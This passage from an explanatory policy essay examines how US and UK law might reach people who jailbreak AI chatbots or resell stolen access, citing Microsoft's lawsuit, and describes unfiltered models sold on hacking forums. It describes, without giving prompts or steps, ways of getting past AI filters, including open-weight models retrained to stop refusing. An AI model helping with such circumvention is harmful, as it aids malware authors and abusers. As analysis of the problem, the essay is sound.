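The computer fraud claim depends on whether the user had permission to use the service. A person with a stolen key doesn't, but someone who types a jailbreak into their own account does, even if the terms forbid that particular request. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not broken the computer fraud law, because he was entitled to use the database. A developer could argue that forbidden answers are more like a locked part of the database, but that case would be much harder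 to win than one over a stolen key.

The circumvention claims come from copyright law, which protects technical measures that effectively control access to a copyrighted work. Microsoft's software is the copyrighted work, and the key controls access to it. In December 2025, a US court considered a weaker barrier, robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a site. Sookman (2025) reports that the court compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign and ruled that it did not effectively control access.

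Unlike a sign, a filter stops some requests. But a paying customer who gets past it was already using Microsoft's software legally, so it is less clear which copyrighted work the filter was protecting. Microsoft argues that the filtering software is itself a creative work, and that the defendants gained access to parts of its software that would otherwise have been closed to them. If a court accepted this, the law could apply to jailbreakers who use their own accounts.

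Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or $500,000 to $6.25 million in total. It made the same request for trafficking in the tools. The racketeering claim could triple its damages and lets Microsoft treat toolmakers, resellers and some users as one operation. Microsoft has to show a pattern of specific crimes for that claim, and it relies on wire fraud and the trade in stolen credentials, neither of which a person commits by posting a prompt for free.

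### Could the law reach people who only post jailbreaks?

The trafficking claim comes closest to applying to the poster, because it covers people who supply a tool without using it. But a court would first have to decide that a paragraph of ordinary English counts as technology designed for circumvention. The poster may also have broken a company's terms of service, such as those X has had in place since January 2026, but the usual penalty is losing the account.

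Legislators could write a new law. In February 2025 the British government proposed banning AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse images, as well as the possession of manuals that teach people to use AI for such abuse. The proposal covers instructions only if they are for that one kind of harm. A general law against sharing jailbreaks would cover much more, including a prompt that gets a chatbot to write a gory scene for a novel.

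The free-speech objection is that a jailbreak prompt is text, and people have legitimate reasons to publish it, as when a journalist wants to show that a company's safety claims are false. American courts have allowed some limits on publishing text that works like a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. Prosecutors could argue that a jailbreak also works as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot. A defendant could reply that it works only because the model responds wrongly to the text, and that the company can retrain the model.

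Security researchers have a more practical objection to a broad ban, which might have kept Shen and colleagues from publishing the jailbreaks that other researchers used to build and test detectors. Researchers would also have less leverage when a company ignores a report, because they could no longer publish the prompt to show that it still works.

American copyright law has an exception for security testing, but only with permission from the computer's owner. In 2024 AI researchers asked for a broader exemption. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from copyright law. An exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

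A narrower law could apply only to people who sell jailbreaks or who share them intending to help with a serious crime. It would not cover most forum members, since evidence suggests that many are curious, bored or annoyed by refusals. It would also not cover someone who carelessly posts a prompt that a criminal later copies. Closing a jailbreak forum would also fail to stop some harmful sharing, because people can still share the prompts in private groups.

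### Buyers who move to unfiltered services

People who lose access to a stolen key or a working jailbreak can turn to a service that never had filters. On 24 August 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos found an advertisement for one called Luciferus on a hacking forum. The seller promised answers "without moral or ethical restrictions" and offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*).

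The forum advertisement listed subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's own website listed $22 to about $47. Sophos asked the cheapest version to write a simple program for controlling someone else's computer, and it produced source code. The researchers didn't run the code, so they didn't establish whether it worked.

The seller claimed its model was proprietary, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was based on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A seller can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters, and further training can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse.

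Some "uncensored" services rely on other companies' models. Researchers at Cato Networks traced two tools sold on hacking forums to models from xAI and Mistral, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. If a tool sends its requests to the developer's own servers, the developer can look for them in its logs and close the seller's account, but it can't do this if the tool runs on downloaded parameters. Buyers may not know which kind of tool they are paying for.

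Suppose a buyer values a month of unfiltered access to a leading company's model at $150, and a reseller sells stolen access for $40. The buyer could instead pay $35 for a weaker unfiltered service that they value at $70, for a net gain of $35. If the stolen access works a share s of the time, its net gain is 150s − 40, which is less than $35 when s is below one half. Microsoft could therefore get this buyer to switch to the weaker service by keeping resellers offline more than half the time, even if it caught no one.

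The switch still reduces what the buyer can do, because the replacement is weaker. An open-weight image generator may be good enough to make sexual images of celebrities, and the victims are no better off if the images come from another model. But for difficult hacking, losing access to a stronger model could stop some attacks. Enforcement against resellers is therefore likely to prevent more harm where the hosted model is much better than the free alternative.

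The number of unfiltered products is a poor measure of how many people have moved to them. A security executive told The Record in 2025 that hundreds of uncensored models were available on the dark web, but many could have few users. Markovic gives no subscriber numbers for Luciferus. Payment records from a seized service would be much better evidence, especially if investigators could tell which customers had previously bought stolen access. These records would leave out people who run a model at home, and download counts don't show whether someone wants malware or a private writing assistant.

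Most of Microsoft's legal claims would not work against a seller who runs an open-weight model on rented computers, because the seller doesn't need a stolen key or anyone else's account and has no filter to get past. Prosecutors would have to rely on what the seller knowingly helped customers do, such as writing malware, and an advertisement on a hacking forum could help them prove it.
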